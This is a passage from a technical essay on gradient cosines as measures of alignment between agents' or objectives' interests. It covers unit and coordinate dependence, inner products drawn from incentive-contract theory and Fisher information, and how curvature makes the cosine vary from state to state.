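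The size of that second figure depends on the units of both utilities. One can remove the units while keeping the weighting by dividing only after adding up over the states:

pooled cosine = (sum of g₁ · g₂) / √(sum of squared lengths of g₁ × sum of squared lengths of g₂)

In the example, the correlation between the agents' utility changes is −0.998 when one of the ten states is picked at random, followed by a small move in a random direction, with no direction favoured. Multiplying either utility by a positive constant doesn't change this correlation. Applying a curved function f does, because the slope of f varies from state to state, and so does the weight it gives each state. This is less of a problem for agents who maximise expected utility, since their choices among gambles determine their utility up to its zero point and unit. Comparing one agent's stakes in two different states also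 doesn't require any comparison between agents.

The pooled cosine has a weakness too, because a single extreme state or bad measurement can determine the result. The stakes in the tenth state are 100 times as high as in each of the others, but the dot product multiplies the two gradients' lengths, so that state counts 10,000 times as much. When the two averages differ as much as they do here, it makes more sense to report the cosine separately for low and high stakes.

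### Agents at or near their optimum

The cosine is undefined at the peak of an agent's utility, and no value assigned there would make it continuous. For example, let u₁ = −(x² + y²) / 2 and u₂ = x, with gradients (−x, −y) and (1, 0). Agent 1's utility peaks at the origin. The cosine is −1 just to the right of the origin, 0 just above it and +1 just to the left, and it takes every value in between on any circle around the origin, however small. Near the peak, a small move barely changes agent 1's utility.

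Measurement error makes this worse, since researchers usually have to estimate gradients from samples. An error of length 0.02 can turn a gradient of length 1 by only a little more than one degree, but it can turn a gradient of length 0.02 by up to 90 degrees and completely reverse a shorter one. A cosine measured close to an agent's optimum may therefore be mostly noise, yet a mean of many cosines gives it as much weight as any other.

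To avoid dividing by zero when a gradient is zero, Huang and colleagues add a small positive constant to the denominator, which makes the cosine 0. But the constant also makes the cosine depend on scale again when the gradients are short. For example, a constant equal to the product of the two lengths halves the cosine. Fang and colleagues don't use a cosine when one gradient is zero, and let the update follow the other gradient. Sourbut and colleagues face the same problem when a party is indifferent between all outcomes. They assign that party a normalised utility of zero everywhere, which puts its alignment with anyone who is not indifferent at 1/2, the middle of their scale.

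In the forum discussion *how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, one participant proposed full alignment whenever a player's payoff cannot change, because then nobody can act against that player. Another expected the measure to be undefined. When a gradient is zero, it seems best to leave the cosine undefined and report the gradient's length. A value of 0 would look the same as the result for two agents with strong interests whose gradients are at right angles, and a value of 1 would be wrong for an agent at its peak utility, who loses from any move large enough for curvature to matter.

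### Keeping or dropping the scale

The main reason to drop scale is that the unit of each utility is arbitrary, so there may be no fact about how one agent's units compare with another's. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), utilities are comparable exactly when they can all be expressed in a common unit, and a planner who meets certain standard conditions will then maximise their sum. The paper shows that money does not automatically provide such a unit, since comparability can fail even when utilities are defined in terms of money at the same reference prices for everyone.

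A second reason to use the cosine instead of the dot product applies when the measure is an optimization target. *Nexus* (2026), a paper on pretraining neural networks, describes an attempt to train a network so that its gradients for different data agree. Multiplying the overall loss by k multiplies the dot product by k², so training could raise the dot product by lengthening the gradients without improving their agreement. The dot-product version performed much worse than ordinary training, and the researchers switched to the cosine.

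Many decisions do depend on stakes, however. A mediator choosing among the directions in which both sides gain, or a programmer weighting two objectives, has to trade one party's gains against the other's. Scaling both gradients to length 1 also makes this trade, at a rate that changes from state to state. It gives an agent who barely cares about the current move as much influence as one with a great deal at stake. The argument that no common unit exists is a good reason not to read comparisons of stakes into the cosine, but it is a weaker reason to treat the stakes as equal, because that is also a comparison.

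Sourbut and colleagues normalise each party's payoffs once for the whole game. In their experiments they subtract the mean and divide by the Euclidean length, so the score depends only on the correlation between the two lists of payoffs. A participant in the forum discussion had suggested using that correlation itself as the measure. For a group, they compare each agent with the group's total welfare and weight its misalignment by the size of its original payoffs. An agent with stronger preferences therefore counts for more, provided the original units are comparable.

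One can apply the first step to gradients by dividing each utility by its spread over all outcomes before differentiating. This leaves every pairwise cosine unchanged, but the length of a gradient then measures how much is at stake by that agent's own standards. When both vendors are at the beach and utilities are measured in dollars, vendor 2 loses slightly from following the collective gradient, because vendor 1 earns three times as much per customer. The division removes this advantage, so the collective gradient points along (−1, −1) and each vendor gets 55% of its best possible gain.

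Which version is right depends on the vendors' situation. If one person owns both businesses, or if the vendors can pay each other, a dollar counts the same whichever vendor earns it, so the first version is the relevant one. Otherwise, the second treats them more evenly. But the second version also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Adding an outcome in which both vendors win $10,000 makes the spreads of their payoffs nearly equal, so dividing by the spreads hardly changes the ratio between their gradients, and vendor 2 again loses from following the collective gradient.

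## Why the cosine depends on the choice of coordinates

Suppose that two agents' utilities depend on x and y, and that their gradients are (2, 1) and (1, −1). Both agents want x to rise, but agent 1 wants y to rise and agent 2 wants it to fall. The dot product is 2 − 1 = 1 and the gradient cosine is 0.32. Now suppose that y is a distance and we measure it in yards instead of feet. A change of one yard has three times the effect of a change of one foot, so the gradients become (2, 3) and (1, −3). The dot product is now 2 − 9 = −7 and the cosine is −0.61. The change of units has moved the cosine from mild agreement to marked conflict, although neither agent's preferences have changed.

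Changing the unit of a variable rescales the same entry of every gradient, which changes how much that variable counts, whereas rescaling a utility multiplies a whole gradient by one number and leaves the variables' relative weights alone. The agents agree about x and disagree about y, so summarizing their alignment in one number requires weighing the agreement against the disagreement. The ordinary dot product treats one unit of x as equal to one unit of y, and nothing in the utilities justifies that.

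Even the direction in which an agent gains fastest depends on the units. With y in feet, agent 1's gradient points in the direction where y rises 1 foot for every 2 units of x. With y in yards, it points in the direction where y rises 3 yards, or 9 feet, for every 2 units of x. The directions differ because "fastest" means the largest gain per unit of distance, and the same change in y counts as a smaller distance in yards than in feet.

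*On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a mountaineer who plans the steepest route to a summit by drawing a line perpendicular to the contours on a map. This method works on an accurate map but gives a different route on a sheared one. The route from the accurate map is the right one, because physical space has its own lengths and angles. The same is true for the three households and their bus stop, since a metre north is as long as a metre east.

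A salary and a number of widgets have no common unit. In Kersten and Noronha's wage negotiation, the cosine at the settlement was about −0.82 with salary and widgets both in thousands. Counting the widgets in hundreds instead changes the cosine to −0.98 and narrows the band of directions that help both parties from 35 degrees to about 12. The band still contains the same deals, so adding 100 widgets and $150 benefits both sides under either choice of units.

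### The transformation rule

A general change of coordinates writes the old variables as smooth functions of new ones. Its *Jacobian*, J, is a table of rates. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which old variable i changes as new variable j rises. By the chain rule,

new gradient = Jᵀ × old gradient

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. Moves follow a different rule:

new move = J⁻¹ × old move

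Switching y from feet to yards triples the y entry in each gradient and divides the y entry in each move by three. These changes cancel in the dot product of a gradient with a move, so each agent's predicted gain from a given move stays the same. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) therefore treats moves as vectors and lists of rates as covectors, which are different kinds of object even though both look like lists of numbers.

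A change of coordinates turns the dot product of two gradients, g₁ᵀg₂, into g₁ᵀJJᵀg₂, where J is the Jacobian of the old coordinates with respect to the new ones. The two expressions are equal for every pair of gradients only if JJᵀ is the identity matrix, as it is when the change only rotates or reflects the axes.

Even a simple change of variables can change the sign of the cosine. In the prisoner's dilemma at mutual defection, the gradients with respect to p and q are (−1, 4) and (4, −1), with a cosine of −0.47. A researcher could instead describe the players by their average probability of cooperating, (p + q)/2, and the difference between their probabilities, p − q, which together contain the same information as p and q. The gradients are then (3, −2.5) and (3, 2.5), and the cosine is +0.18.

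Changing the units of p and q separately could not have made the cosine positive here. The players want opposite changes in each probability, so both terms of the dot product are negative whatever the units. The cosine can become positive in the new variables because they mix p with q, and both players want to move the average of p and q in the same direction.

### Any cosine is possible

For two gradients that are not parallel, meaning that they point neither the same way nor in exactly opposite directions, some linear change of coordinates gives any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. To prove this, let c be the desired value, and write v for a move away from the current state. With two variables in the joint state, take as new variables

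z₁ = g₁ · v

z₂ = (g₂ · v − c × g₁ · v) / √(1 − c²)

Because the gradients are not parallel, z₁ and z₂ together determine v, so they are valid coordinates. To first order, u₁ changes by z₁, and u₂ changes by c × z₁ + √(1 − c²) × z₂. The gradients in the new coordinates are therefore (1, 0) and (c, √(1 − c²)). Both have length 1, so their cosine equals their dot product, c. If the joint state has more than two variables, we can add linear combinations of the original variables as coordinates until the full set determines v. Neither utility's first-order change depends on the added coordinates.

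The cosine between the gradients (2, 1) and (1, −1) becomes 0.9 in the coordinates z₁ = 2x + y and z₂ ≈ −1.84x − 4.36y, where x and y now stand for changes from the current state.

This construction fixes the cosine at one state, but a curved change of coordinates can fix it over a whole neighbourhood. With two variables, one can use the utilities themselves as coordinates near any state where their gradients are not parallel. The gradients are then (1, 0) and (0, 1) throughout the neighbourhood, so the cosine is 0 there. People use these coordinates when they plot the possible outcomes of a negotiation by the two parties' payoffs.

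### What survives

Some conclusions from earlier sections hold in all coordinates:

- **The effect of a specified move.** Each agent's first-order gain or loss is the same once one has translated the move.
- **Exact agreement and exact opposition.** If g₂ is a positive or negative multiple of g₁, then Jᵀg₂ is the same multiple of Jᵀg₁.
- **The existence of a jointly improving direction.** A move that helps everyone in one description helps everyone in another.

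The last point also follows from Gordan's theorem, since a weighted average of the gradients is zero after every gradient is multiplied by Jᵀ exactly when it was zero before. Suppose one of the three households lives due north of the bus stop, and a map uses a unit twice as large for north–south distances. The pairwise cosines, which are all −0.5 on a map with equal units, become −0.76, −0.76 and +0.14. The gradients still add up to zero, and still no small move helps all three households.

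The choice of coordinates affects the width of the band, the share of its best gain that every agent can get at once, and the chance that two agents agree on a random move. It also affects Kersten and Noronha's distinction between strong and weak opposition, but not their definition of strict opposition.

Compromises based on angles also depend on the coordinates, so changing the units of the issues changes which deal is in the middle of the band. A mediator who finds each party's preferred direction by asking about "moves of equal length" has already chosen how many widgets count as the same distance as one dollar. With two issues, the equal-directional-derivative method picks the same deal in all coordinates, but that deal depends on the units of the utilities.

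### Identical networks with different gradients

Sensible coordinates are hard to choose for a neural network, because many equally good sets of weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, an attention head, the part of a language model that determines how much each word draws on others, contains two sets of weights called queries and keys. Its attention scores depend only on their product. Doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every output unchanged, but it halves the gradient for the queries and doubles the gradient for the keys.

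*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) uses such rescalings to test decisions based on gradient length. Kim rewrote trained networks, checked that their predictions stayed the same, and ranked the attention heads of a layer by gradient length before and after. In 66 tests on language classifiers, the median overlap between the top three heads was one in three. Kim also removed the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients from two equivalent versions of one classifier. The two selections differed in 4 of 22 heads, and the resulting accuracies were 50.92% and 94.84%. The paper also proves that suitable rescalings can produce any ranking of the heads, as long as their gradients are nonzero.

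Kim measured lengths, but the same rescalings also affect angles. Take a tiny network with weights a, b and n, and let u₁ = ab + 2n and u₂ = −ab + 2n. With a = b = 1, the gradients are (1, 1, 2) and (−1, −1, 2), and their cosine is 0.33. With a = 3 and b = 1/3, the product ab is still 1, so both utilities keep the same values. But the gradients are now (1/3, 3, 2) and (−1/3, −3, 2), and their cosine is −0.39. A test like FCGrad's would find a conflict in the second version of this network but not in the first.

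It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary training. Kim's most dramatic results come from rescalings that Kim imposed. The eight public models in the study were already unbalanced, but only slightly, and factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance them. But Kim points out that engineers routinely rescale weights when they compress a model, without considering the effect on its gradients. Balancing every pair of weights before taking gradients made the decisions agree in all of Kim's tests. This agreement does not make the balanced version the right one, and the shared decision sometimes still damaged the network.

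### Supplying an inner product

The missing ingredient is a rule for the length of a move. One can supply it as a symmetric matrix M, chosen so that the squared length of a move v is vᵀMv and every nonzero move has a positive length. Among moves of a given length, an agent with gradient g then gains most from the one in the direction M⁻¹g. The cosine of the angle between two agents' best directions, with M as the inner product, is

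cos θ = g₁ᵀM⁻¹g₂ / √(g₁ᵀM⁻¹g₁ × g₂ᵀM⁻¹g₂)

The ordinary cosine is the special case where M is the identity matrix. For any other M, the earlier interpretations of the cosine still hold if we measure lengths with M.

In new coordinates, M becomes JᵀMJ, and the Jacobians cancel in the formula. If feet are the right unit for y in the opening example, M is the identity matrix in feet. In yards, its diagonal entries are 1 and 9, so the formula divides the product of the gradients' y-components by 9. The inner product is then 2 − 9/9 = 1, as it was in feet, and the cosine is again 0.32.

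Kristiadi and colleagues argue that this works for every choice of M. They attribute inconsistencies to researchers using the identity matrix without writing it down, changing coordinates, and then using the identity matrix again. That is correct, but it only guarantees that everyone who starts from the same M will get the same answer. With n variables, M has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries, which may also vary from state to state. Surace and colleagues conclude that a theory based on gradients predicts little until something constrains these entries.

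### Incentive contracts

Economists who study incentive pay know which inner product to use. An employer often cannot observe how an employee divides effort among several tasks, and has to base pay on a performance measure that may reward the wrong things. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, mention standardised tests, which may lead teachers to raise scores without improving the school's real results.

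Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Let d be the gradient of the employer's objective with respect to effort. Its entries are the *marginal products* of effort, each the benefit of one more unit of effort on one task. Let b be the corresponding gradient for the performance measure. Baker measures distortion by the angle between d and b.

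Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows what this angle is worth. Suppose that an employee who makes the efforts in the list a bears a cost of a · a / 2, is indifferent to risk, and earns s for each unit of measured performance on top of a fixed wage. The derivation has four steps:

1. The employee maximises s(b · a) − a · a / 2, and so chooses the efforts a = s × b.
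2. The surplus, which is the employer's benefit minus the cost of effort, is s(d · b) − s²(b · b) / 2.
3. The best rate of pay is s = (d · b) / (b · b), which gives a surplus of (d · b)² / (2 × b · b).
4. An employer who could dictate effort directly would choose a = d, for a surplus of d · d / 2.

Dividing the third result by the fourth gives

share of the best possible surplus = (d · b)² / ((d · d) × (b · b)) = cos² θ

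A measure with a cosine of 0.5 therefore yields a quarter of the surplus that perfect control would produce. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, which is appropriate because the employer can choose a negative s and pay less when the measure rises. A measure with a cosine of −1 is then as useful as one with a cosine of 1.

In Budde's example, the employer benefits only from the first of two tasks, so d = (1, 0), but the measure counts both equally, so b = (1, 1). The squared cosine between d and b is 1/2. Under the best contract, the employee puts an effort of 1/2 into each task, so half the effort is wasted.

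### When tasks interact

This result depends on the cost of effort. The formula a · a / 2 makes all tasks equally costly and independent of each other. Budde generalises it to aᵀKa, where K is a symmetric matrix that may give tasks different costs and let work on one affect the cost of another. The employee now chooses a = (s/2) × K⁻¹b, and repeating the four steps gives

share of the best possible surplus = (dᵀK⁻¹b)² / ((dᵀK⁻¹d) × (bᵀK⁻¹b))

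This is the square of the general cosine with M = K. The formula printed in Budde's paper has dᵀKd instead of dᵀK⁻¹d, which must be a slip.

The example confirms this. Let the cost be a₁² + a₂² − a₁a₂, so that work on either task lowers the marginal cost of the other. K has 1s on the diagonal and −1/2 elsewhere, and K⁻¹ has 4/3 on the diagonal and 2/3 elsewhere. With the same d and b as before, dᵀK⁻¹b = 2, bᵀK⁻¹b = 4 and dᵀK⁻¹d = 4/3. The share is 4 / (4 × 4/3) = 3/4, as Budde says. The printed formula would give 1, which would mean that the employer loses nothing by rewarding a worthless task.

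We can also check the answer without a formula for angles. The best efforts are 2/3 on the useful task and 1/3 on the worthless one, because some work on the worthless task lowers the cost of the useful one. They produce a benefit of 2/3 at a cost of 1/3, for a surplus of 1/3. The best contract leads to efforts of 1/2 and 1/2, with a benefit of 1/2, a cost of 1/4 and a surplus of 1/4. The ratio of the second surplus to the first is 3/4. The lists d and b are the same in both versions of the example, but the measure is less harmful in this one because the employer wants some of the effort that the measure draws to the worthless task.

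Budde describes the new measure as the squared cosine of the angle between the best efforts and the efforts under the contract. The ordinary dot product would give 0.9, because the efforts are proportional to (2, 1) and (1, 1). The correct value, 3/4, comes from using K as the inner product, because efforts are moves. Marginal products are gradients, so their inner product uses the inverse of K.

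One can also keep the ordinary dot product and redefine the tasks. Budde's new tasks are √3(a₂ − a₁)/2 and (a₁ + a₂)/2, which make the cost a sum of two squares. The marginal products become about (−0.58, 1) for the objective and (0, 2) for the measure, and the square of their ordinary cosine is again 3/4. But as Budde admits, the first new task includes a negative amount of an old one, so it is hard to interpret as work that somebody could do.

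### The tilt towards easy tasks

An employer with a risk-averse employee may prefer a distorted measure to a perfectly aligned one. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, found that the best measure is "tilted toward tasks that the agent finds easy." The comparison is between measures that respond equally strongly to effort relative to their noise, meaning that they share the same ρ = (b · b) / σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise.

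An earlier version, *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off* (Schnedler, 2006), contains the formula for the best measure. Suppose that a unit of effort on task 1 costs c times as much as on task 2, with a total cost of (c × a₁² + a₂²) / 2, and let r be the employee's aversion to risk. Then

b₁ / b₂ = (d₁ / d₂) × (ρ + r) / (ρ + c × r)

If the employee doesn't mind risk, r is 0 and the best measure is aligned with the objective. But if r = ρ = 1, c = 9 and the employer values both tasks equally, the best measure gives the easy task five times the weight of the hard one and produces a surplus about 29% larger than the aligned measure does.

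Schnedler traces the tilt to the way the comparison holds risk constant. The squared length b · b treats all tasks alike, but a measure that emphasises easy tasks gets more response from the employee for the same noise. If one replaces b · b with bᵀK⁻¹b, where K is the cost matrix, the best measure is again the aligned one. So the ordinary dot product was the wrong choice for lengths as well as for angles. Rescaling the tasks until they are equally costly doesn't help unless one also adjusts the measure of noise, because rescaling changes ρ.

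Budde's example shows the same effect. When the tasks interact and the distorted measure (1, 1) has twice the noise variance of the aligned measure (1, 0), the two have the same ρ. But if the employee's risk aversion is above 2, the employer does better with the distorted measure, because its response relative to noise is 1.5 times that of the aligned measure after accounting for the cost of effort.

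### Cost of change as the inner product

A general approach, based on the contract example, is to let the length of a move reflect its cost. The gradient cosine is then the fraction of its maximum gain that agent 2 gets when agent 1 decides how to spend a fixed budget for change. For the earlier gradients (2, 1) and (1, −1), if a move costs x² + k × y², the numerator of the cosine is 2 − 1/k, so the agents are in conflict if k is less than 1/2. This is because they disagree about y, and the same budget can change y more when k is small.

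The approach needs a cost function that is the same whoever chooses the move. In a contract, only the employee makes an effort, so there is one cost function, but two firms negotiating over wages and production may each find different changes costly. The cost must also be roughly quadratic, because otherwise there is no inner product. Suppose the cost were instead the sum of the absolute changes in x and y. Agent 1 would use its whole budget to raise x, which would also give agent 2 its best possible gain. But agent 2 gains equally from raising x and from lowering y. Agent 1 gets its own best gain if agent 2 raises x and loses half that amount if agent 2 lowers y, so no cosine can summarise the result.

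### Likelihood as the inner product

Instead of asking what changes cost, one can ask which changes are likely. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of small random moves that average zero. It has the variance of each variable on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere. The correlation between two agents' utility changes is then

g₁ᵀΣg₂ / √(g₁ᵀΣg₁ × g₂ᵀΣg₂)

which is the general cosine with Σ in place of M⁻¹. Variables that move a lot count for more. If the moves also follow a normal distribution, the formula for the chance that two agents agree holds with this cosine.

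In the prisoner's dilemma at mutual defection, suppose that changes in p and q have equal variances and correlation t. The cosine is then (17t − 8) / (17 − 8t), which is −0.47 if the changes are uncorrelated and +0.53 if t is 0.8. The cosine is higher with the positive correlation because players who change their behaviour together mostly gain or lose together. Someone who applies the ordinary dot product to the average and the gap gets +0.18, and is in effect assuming that t is 0.6.

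This inner product is well suited to cases where outside events, such as shifts in prices or weather, drive the changes, because one can estimate Σ from records. It is less suitable when the agents drive the changes. Two players with a history of working together would seem better aligned than two strangers with the same pair of utilities, so the cosine would reflect how agents have behaved as well as what they want. Past moves may also miss directions that matter. If p and q have always moved in step, t and the cosine are both 1, even though the players would disagree sharply about a move that raised only p or only q.

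### Fisher information

When the variables are parameters of a probability distribution, such as an agent's policy, there is a third candidate. One can measure a move by how much it changes the distribution instead of how much it changes the parameters. The *Fisher information matrix* does this. To compute it, take the gradient of the logarithm of each outcome's probability, multiply the entries of that gradient in pairs, and average the products over the outcomes. For a single probability p of going to the beach, the rates are 1/p for going and −1/(1 − p) for staying away, and their average square is

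1/p + 1/(1 − p) = 1 / (p(1 − p))

A change from 0.50 to 0.51 therefore has a length of about 0.02, and a change from 0.01 to 0.02 has a length of about 0.10. The second change is easier to detect by watching the vendor, because it doubles the frequency of a rare event.

Shun-ichi Amari proposed in 1998 that learning algorithms should follow the *natural gradient*, F⁻¹g, where F is the Fisher matrix. Its appeal is that recomputing F after a change of parameters automatically gives exactly JᵀFJ. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) proves that the natural gradient then describes the same move in either set of coordinates, provided that F has an inverse.

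Suppose vendor 1 goes to the beach with probability 0.5 and vendor 2 with probability 0.1. Their gradients with respect to these probabilities are (438, −90) and (26, 90). One could also describe each vendor by its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), a common scale for the outputs of neural networks. The gradients with respect to the log-odds are (109.5, −8.1) and (6.5, 8.1).

| Variables | Cosine with the ordinary dot product | Cosine with Fisher information |
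|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Log-odds | 0.57 | 0.32 |

For independent yes-or-no choices like these, F⁻¹ multiplies each term of the dot product by p(1 − p), the variance of the corresponding choice. The Fisher cosine therefore equals the correlation between the payoffs when players randomise, provided each payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's choice.

Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, brought the idea to reinforcement learning. The usual rule changes each parameter in proportion to its entry in the gradient. This makes the units inconsistent, because the change has the parameter's units while the gradient has the inverse of those units. In a problem with two states, following the ordinary gradient led to a long plateau, while following the natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times sooner. It also produced much better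 Tetris play. These results show that the choice of inner product can greatly affect learning, but they do not show that Fisher distances are the right ones for comparing interests.

Any M gives consistent answers if one converts it properly, so invariance alone is no reason to prefer Fisher information. Surace and colleagues mention a stronger argument, a theorem by Chentsov. It shows that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher matrix is the only inner product on probability distributions that stays the same when one replaces data with a summary that loses no relevant information. They add that it is unclear why natural selection would favour a brain that used it. Similarly, how easily an observer could detect a change in a policy has no obvious connection with how much the change should count when two agents' interests conflict. The Fisher matrix is also undefined for a salary or a bus stop,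 because there is no probability distribution.

### Visited states and degenerate matrices

A policy usually specifies a separate distribution over actions for each state, and each distribution has its own Fisher matrix. Kakade averages these matrices, weighting each by how often the policy visits its state, so the inner product depends on the environment as well as on the policy. Kakade acknowledges that other choices are possible. *Covariant Policy Search* instead builds its inner product from the distribution over whole paths through the environment.

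When Kakade rescaled the parameters of one policy by a factor of 10, the natural gradient's learning curves changed somewhat. A likely cause is that Kakade added 0.001 times the identity matrix to F at every step, and this added term does not change with the units of the parameters as F does. The paper instead attributes the change to the weighting by visited states, which is doubtful because the states a policy visits do not depend on those units.

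The addition was necessary because F can become *degenerate*, meaning that some nonzero moves have length zero and F has no inverse. This happens as a policy approaches certainty if the variables are log-odds, whereas the entries of F become infinite if the variables are probabilities. Either way, the Fisher cosine is undefined when both vendors are certain to be at the airport. As their probabilities of going to the beach approach zero, the cosine can approach any value from 0.47 to 1, depending on how quickly one probability shrinks relative to the other.

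Large neural networks are degenerate for another reason. They have so many parameters that some combinations of changes leave the outputs unchanged. Kristiadi and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix then isn't a valid inner product on the parameters. Several substitutes exist, and Thomas, in *GeNGA*, generalises natural gradient ascent to degenerate matrices. But according to *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022), the natural gradient of an overparametrised system depends on the choice of parameters.

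The missing inverse is less of a problem for the cosine. If both utilities depend only on the network's behaviour, a parameter change that doesn't affect the behaviour doesn't affect either utility. The gradients then have no component in the degenerate directions, so g₁ᵀF⁻¹g₂ has the same value in all coordinates for every reasonable substitute for F⁻¹. The choice of substitute can change the parameter changes that make up the natural gradient, but it doesn't change the cosine.

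Computing F is the harder problem. For a network with a million parameters, F has a trillion entries, so researchers approximate it, commonly by keeping only the diagonal, estimating F from observed data, or adding a multiple of the identity matrix. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) tested a diagonal estimate by rescaling a network's layers without changing the network's behaviour. A curvature measure based on the estimate still changed, but much less than the ordinary measure did. A cosine computed from such an estimate will probably still depend on the parameterization, but less than the ordinary cosine does.

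### Choosing between them

The choice of inner product should depend on the question. It should reflect the cost of changes for someone with a limited budget for them, and the likelihood of changes for someone exposed to random events. Fisher information suits questions about changes in behaviour when the parameters that produce the behaviour have no meaning of their own, as in a neural network. Because cosines based on different inner products answer different questions, researchers should report the inner product along with the cosine.

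When there is no good reason to prefer one inner product, we can compute the range of the cosine over the plausible ones. If the squared length of a move (x, y) is x² + k × y² and k could be anything from 1/9 to 1, the cosine for the gradients (2, 1) and (1, −1) ranges from −0.61 to 0.32, so even its sign is unknown. In the wage negotiation, by contrast, union and management want opposite changes in both salary and widgets, and no choice of units for these variables brings the cosine above −0.80. The finding of strong opposition therefore holds as long as salary and widgets remain the variables.

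## Curvature: how the angle changes as the state moves

Even with the variables and inner product fixed, two agents with unchanging goals can have a different gradient cosine at every joint state because their utilities can be curved. After a small move v, an agent's gradient changes by about Hv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of its utility. Unless the utilities are linear, the cosine therefore generally depends on both the agents' goals and their current joint state.

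### Two agents with fixed targets

Suppose that agent 1 wants the joint state to be at a = (−1, 0), agent 2 wants it at b = (1, 0), and each loses half the squared distance between the state and its target:

u₁ = −((x + 1)² + y²) / 2

u₂ = −((x − 1)² + y²) / 2

Each gradient is the arrow from the current state to the agent's target, so the angle between the gradients is the angle between the two targets as seen from that state. At the state (0, h), the gradients are (−1, −h) and (1, −h), and

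cos θ = (h² − 1) / (h² + 1)

| h | Gradient cosine | Angle | Utility of each agent | Largest gain that both can get at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 11° | −50.5 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 37° | −5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 90° | −1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | 127° | −0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0 | −1 | 180° | −0.5 | 0 |

The cosine covers almost its whole range even though the targets stay 2 apart. When the state is far from both targets, the agents want to move it in nearly the same direction. Close to the targets, they disagree only about whether to move it left or right.

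As in the original prisoner's dilemma, the conflict stays constant while the common interest shrinks. The zero-sum part of the utilities has the gradient (−1, 0) for agent 1 at every state, and the team part has the gradient (0, −h). The cosine also changes faster as the agents approach the line between their targets. Each unit of movement down the y-axis adds (0, 1) to both gradients, and the same change turns a short vector more than a long one. Agent 1's gradient therefore turns by less than a degree between h = 10 and h = 9, but by 45 degrees between h = 1 and h = 0.

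Distance alone does not determine the cosine. At (5, 0), both agents want to move left and the cosine is +1. It is still +1 at (1.01, 0), just to the right of agent 2's target, but −1 at (0.99, 0), just to the left.

### Every efficient compromise has a cosine of −1

The efficient states in this example are the points on the line segment between the targets. The cosine is −1 at all of them except the two endpoints, where one gradient is zero.

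If the targets move to (−0.01, 0) and (0.01, 0), the agents want almost the same thing, and their cosine at (0, 1) is 0.9998. At the origin, which is their best compromise, it is still −1, just as it is for targets at (−100, 0) and (100, 0). As the two targets move closer together, the cosine at the best compromise stays at −1 instead of approaching +1. When the targets coincide, both gradients vanish there and the cosine is undefined.

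The same holds for all smooth utilities with nonzero gradients, by Kersten and Noronha's theorem. So at an efficient state in the interior of the feasible set, the gradient cosine cannot rank pairs of agents by how similar their goals are, whichever inner product is used.

Kersten and Noronha acknowledge the related limit that opposition does not distinguish between efficient solutions, although only some of these may be acceptable as compromises. They suggest adding a separate measure of "cooperation", meaning how willing the parties are to negotiate, but do not define it mathematically.

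The cosine can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to monitor agents over time. Two agents that bargain well, or two objectives trained together until no joint improvement remains, will end with a cosine near −1 unless a constraint stops them first. An observer could mistake this for worsening relations, when it results from successful joint improvement.

Even when two states are efficient, the states between them may not be. Kersten and Noronha show two opening offers at which the parties are in strict opposition, and an inefficient compromise between them. For example, take u₁ = −(x² + 4y²) / 2 and u₂ = −(4(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²) / 2, so that agent 1 cares more about y and agent 2 cares more about x. The states (0.50, 0.06) and (0.94, 0.50) are both efficient, to two decimals. At their midpoint, (0.72, 0.28), the cosine is −0.91 and both agents would prefer (0.80, 0.20). The efficient states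 form a curve because the two utilities have different second derivatives. If the utilities were linear, strict opposition at the opening offers would guarantee that the compromise was efficient too, which is why Kersten and Noronha warn against replacing curved utilities with linear approximations when the parties are strictly opposed.

### Measuring somewhere else

One reply is to measure the cosine at a reference state instead, such as the situation that will continue if talks fail. This works if the reference state has a meaning of its own. Otherwise, the choice of state can decide which pair of agents counts as more aligned. Take the original pair, with targets at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a second pair with targets at (0, −1) and (0, 1). At (0, 3), the first pair has a cosine of 0.8 and the second has a cosine of 1. At (3, 0), the values are swapped.

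The cosine between two tasks' gradients can depend on when in training it is measured. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, Ibrahim (2026) trained simulated resistor networks on one task and then on another. Each network's inputs are the voltages set at two nodes, and its output is the voltage at an output node. Task A requires an output of 1 for the inputs (1, 0) and 0 for (0, 1). The second task requires α and 1 − α for the same inputs, so it is identical to task A if α is 1 and reverses it if α is 0. Ibrahim measured the cosine between the two tasks' gradients at several points during training on task A. It was stable for identical and for reversed tasks, but varied for the tasks in between.

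This happens because the circuit's output voltage is a weighted average of the two input voltages. If p is the weight on the first input, the network's answers are p and 1 − p. Task A is best met at p = 1, and the second task at p = α. Both gradients lie along the gradient of p, so their cosine can only be +1 or −1. In the run that Ibrahim reports in detail, the losses imply that training on task A raised p from about 0.36 to 0.72. For a second task with α = 0.5, the cosine would therefore have been +1 at the beginning and −1 at the end.

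Ibrahim therefore calls the cosine a "local diagnostic" of conflict between tasks. In a further test with randomly chosen second tasks, the initial cosine correlated at −0.69 with forgetting, the rise in task A's loss after training on the second task. The difference between the second task's two required outputs correlated with forgetting at −0.94. That difference determines which p is best for the second task, whereas the cosine only shows on which side of the current p that value lies.

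### Averaging over a region

Another reply is to average the cosine over many states. The means below are taken over a disc of radius 1 around the origin, with every point weighted equally.

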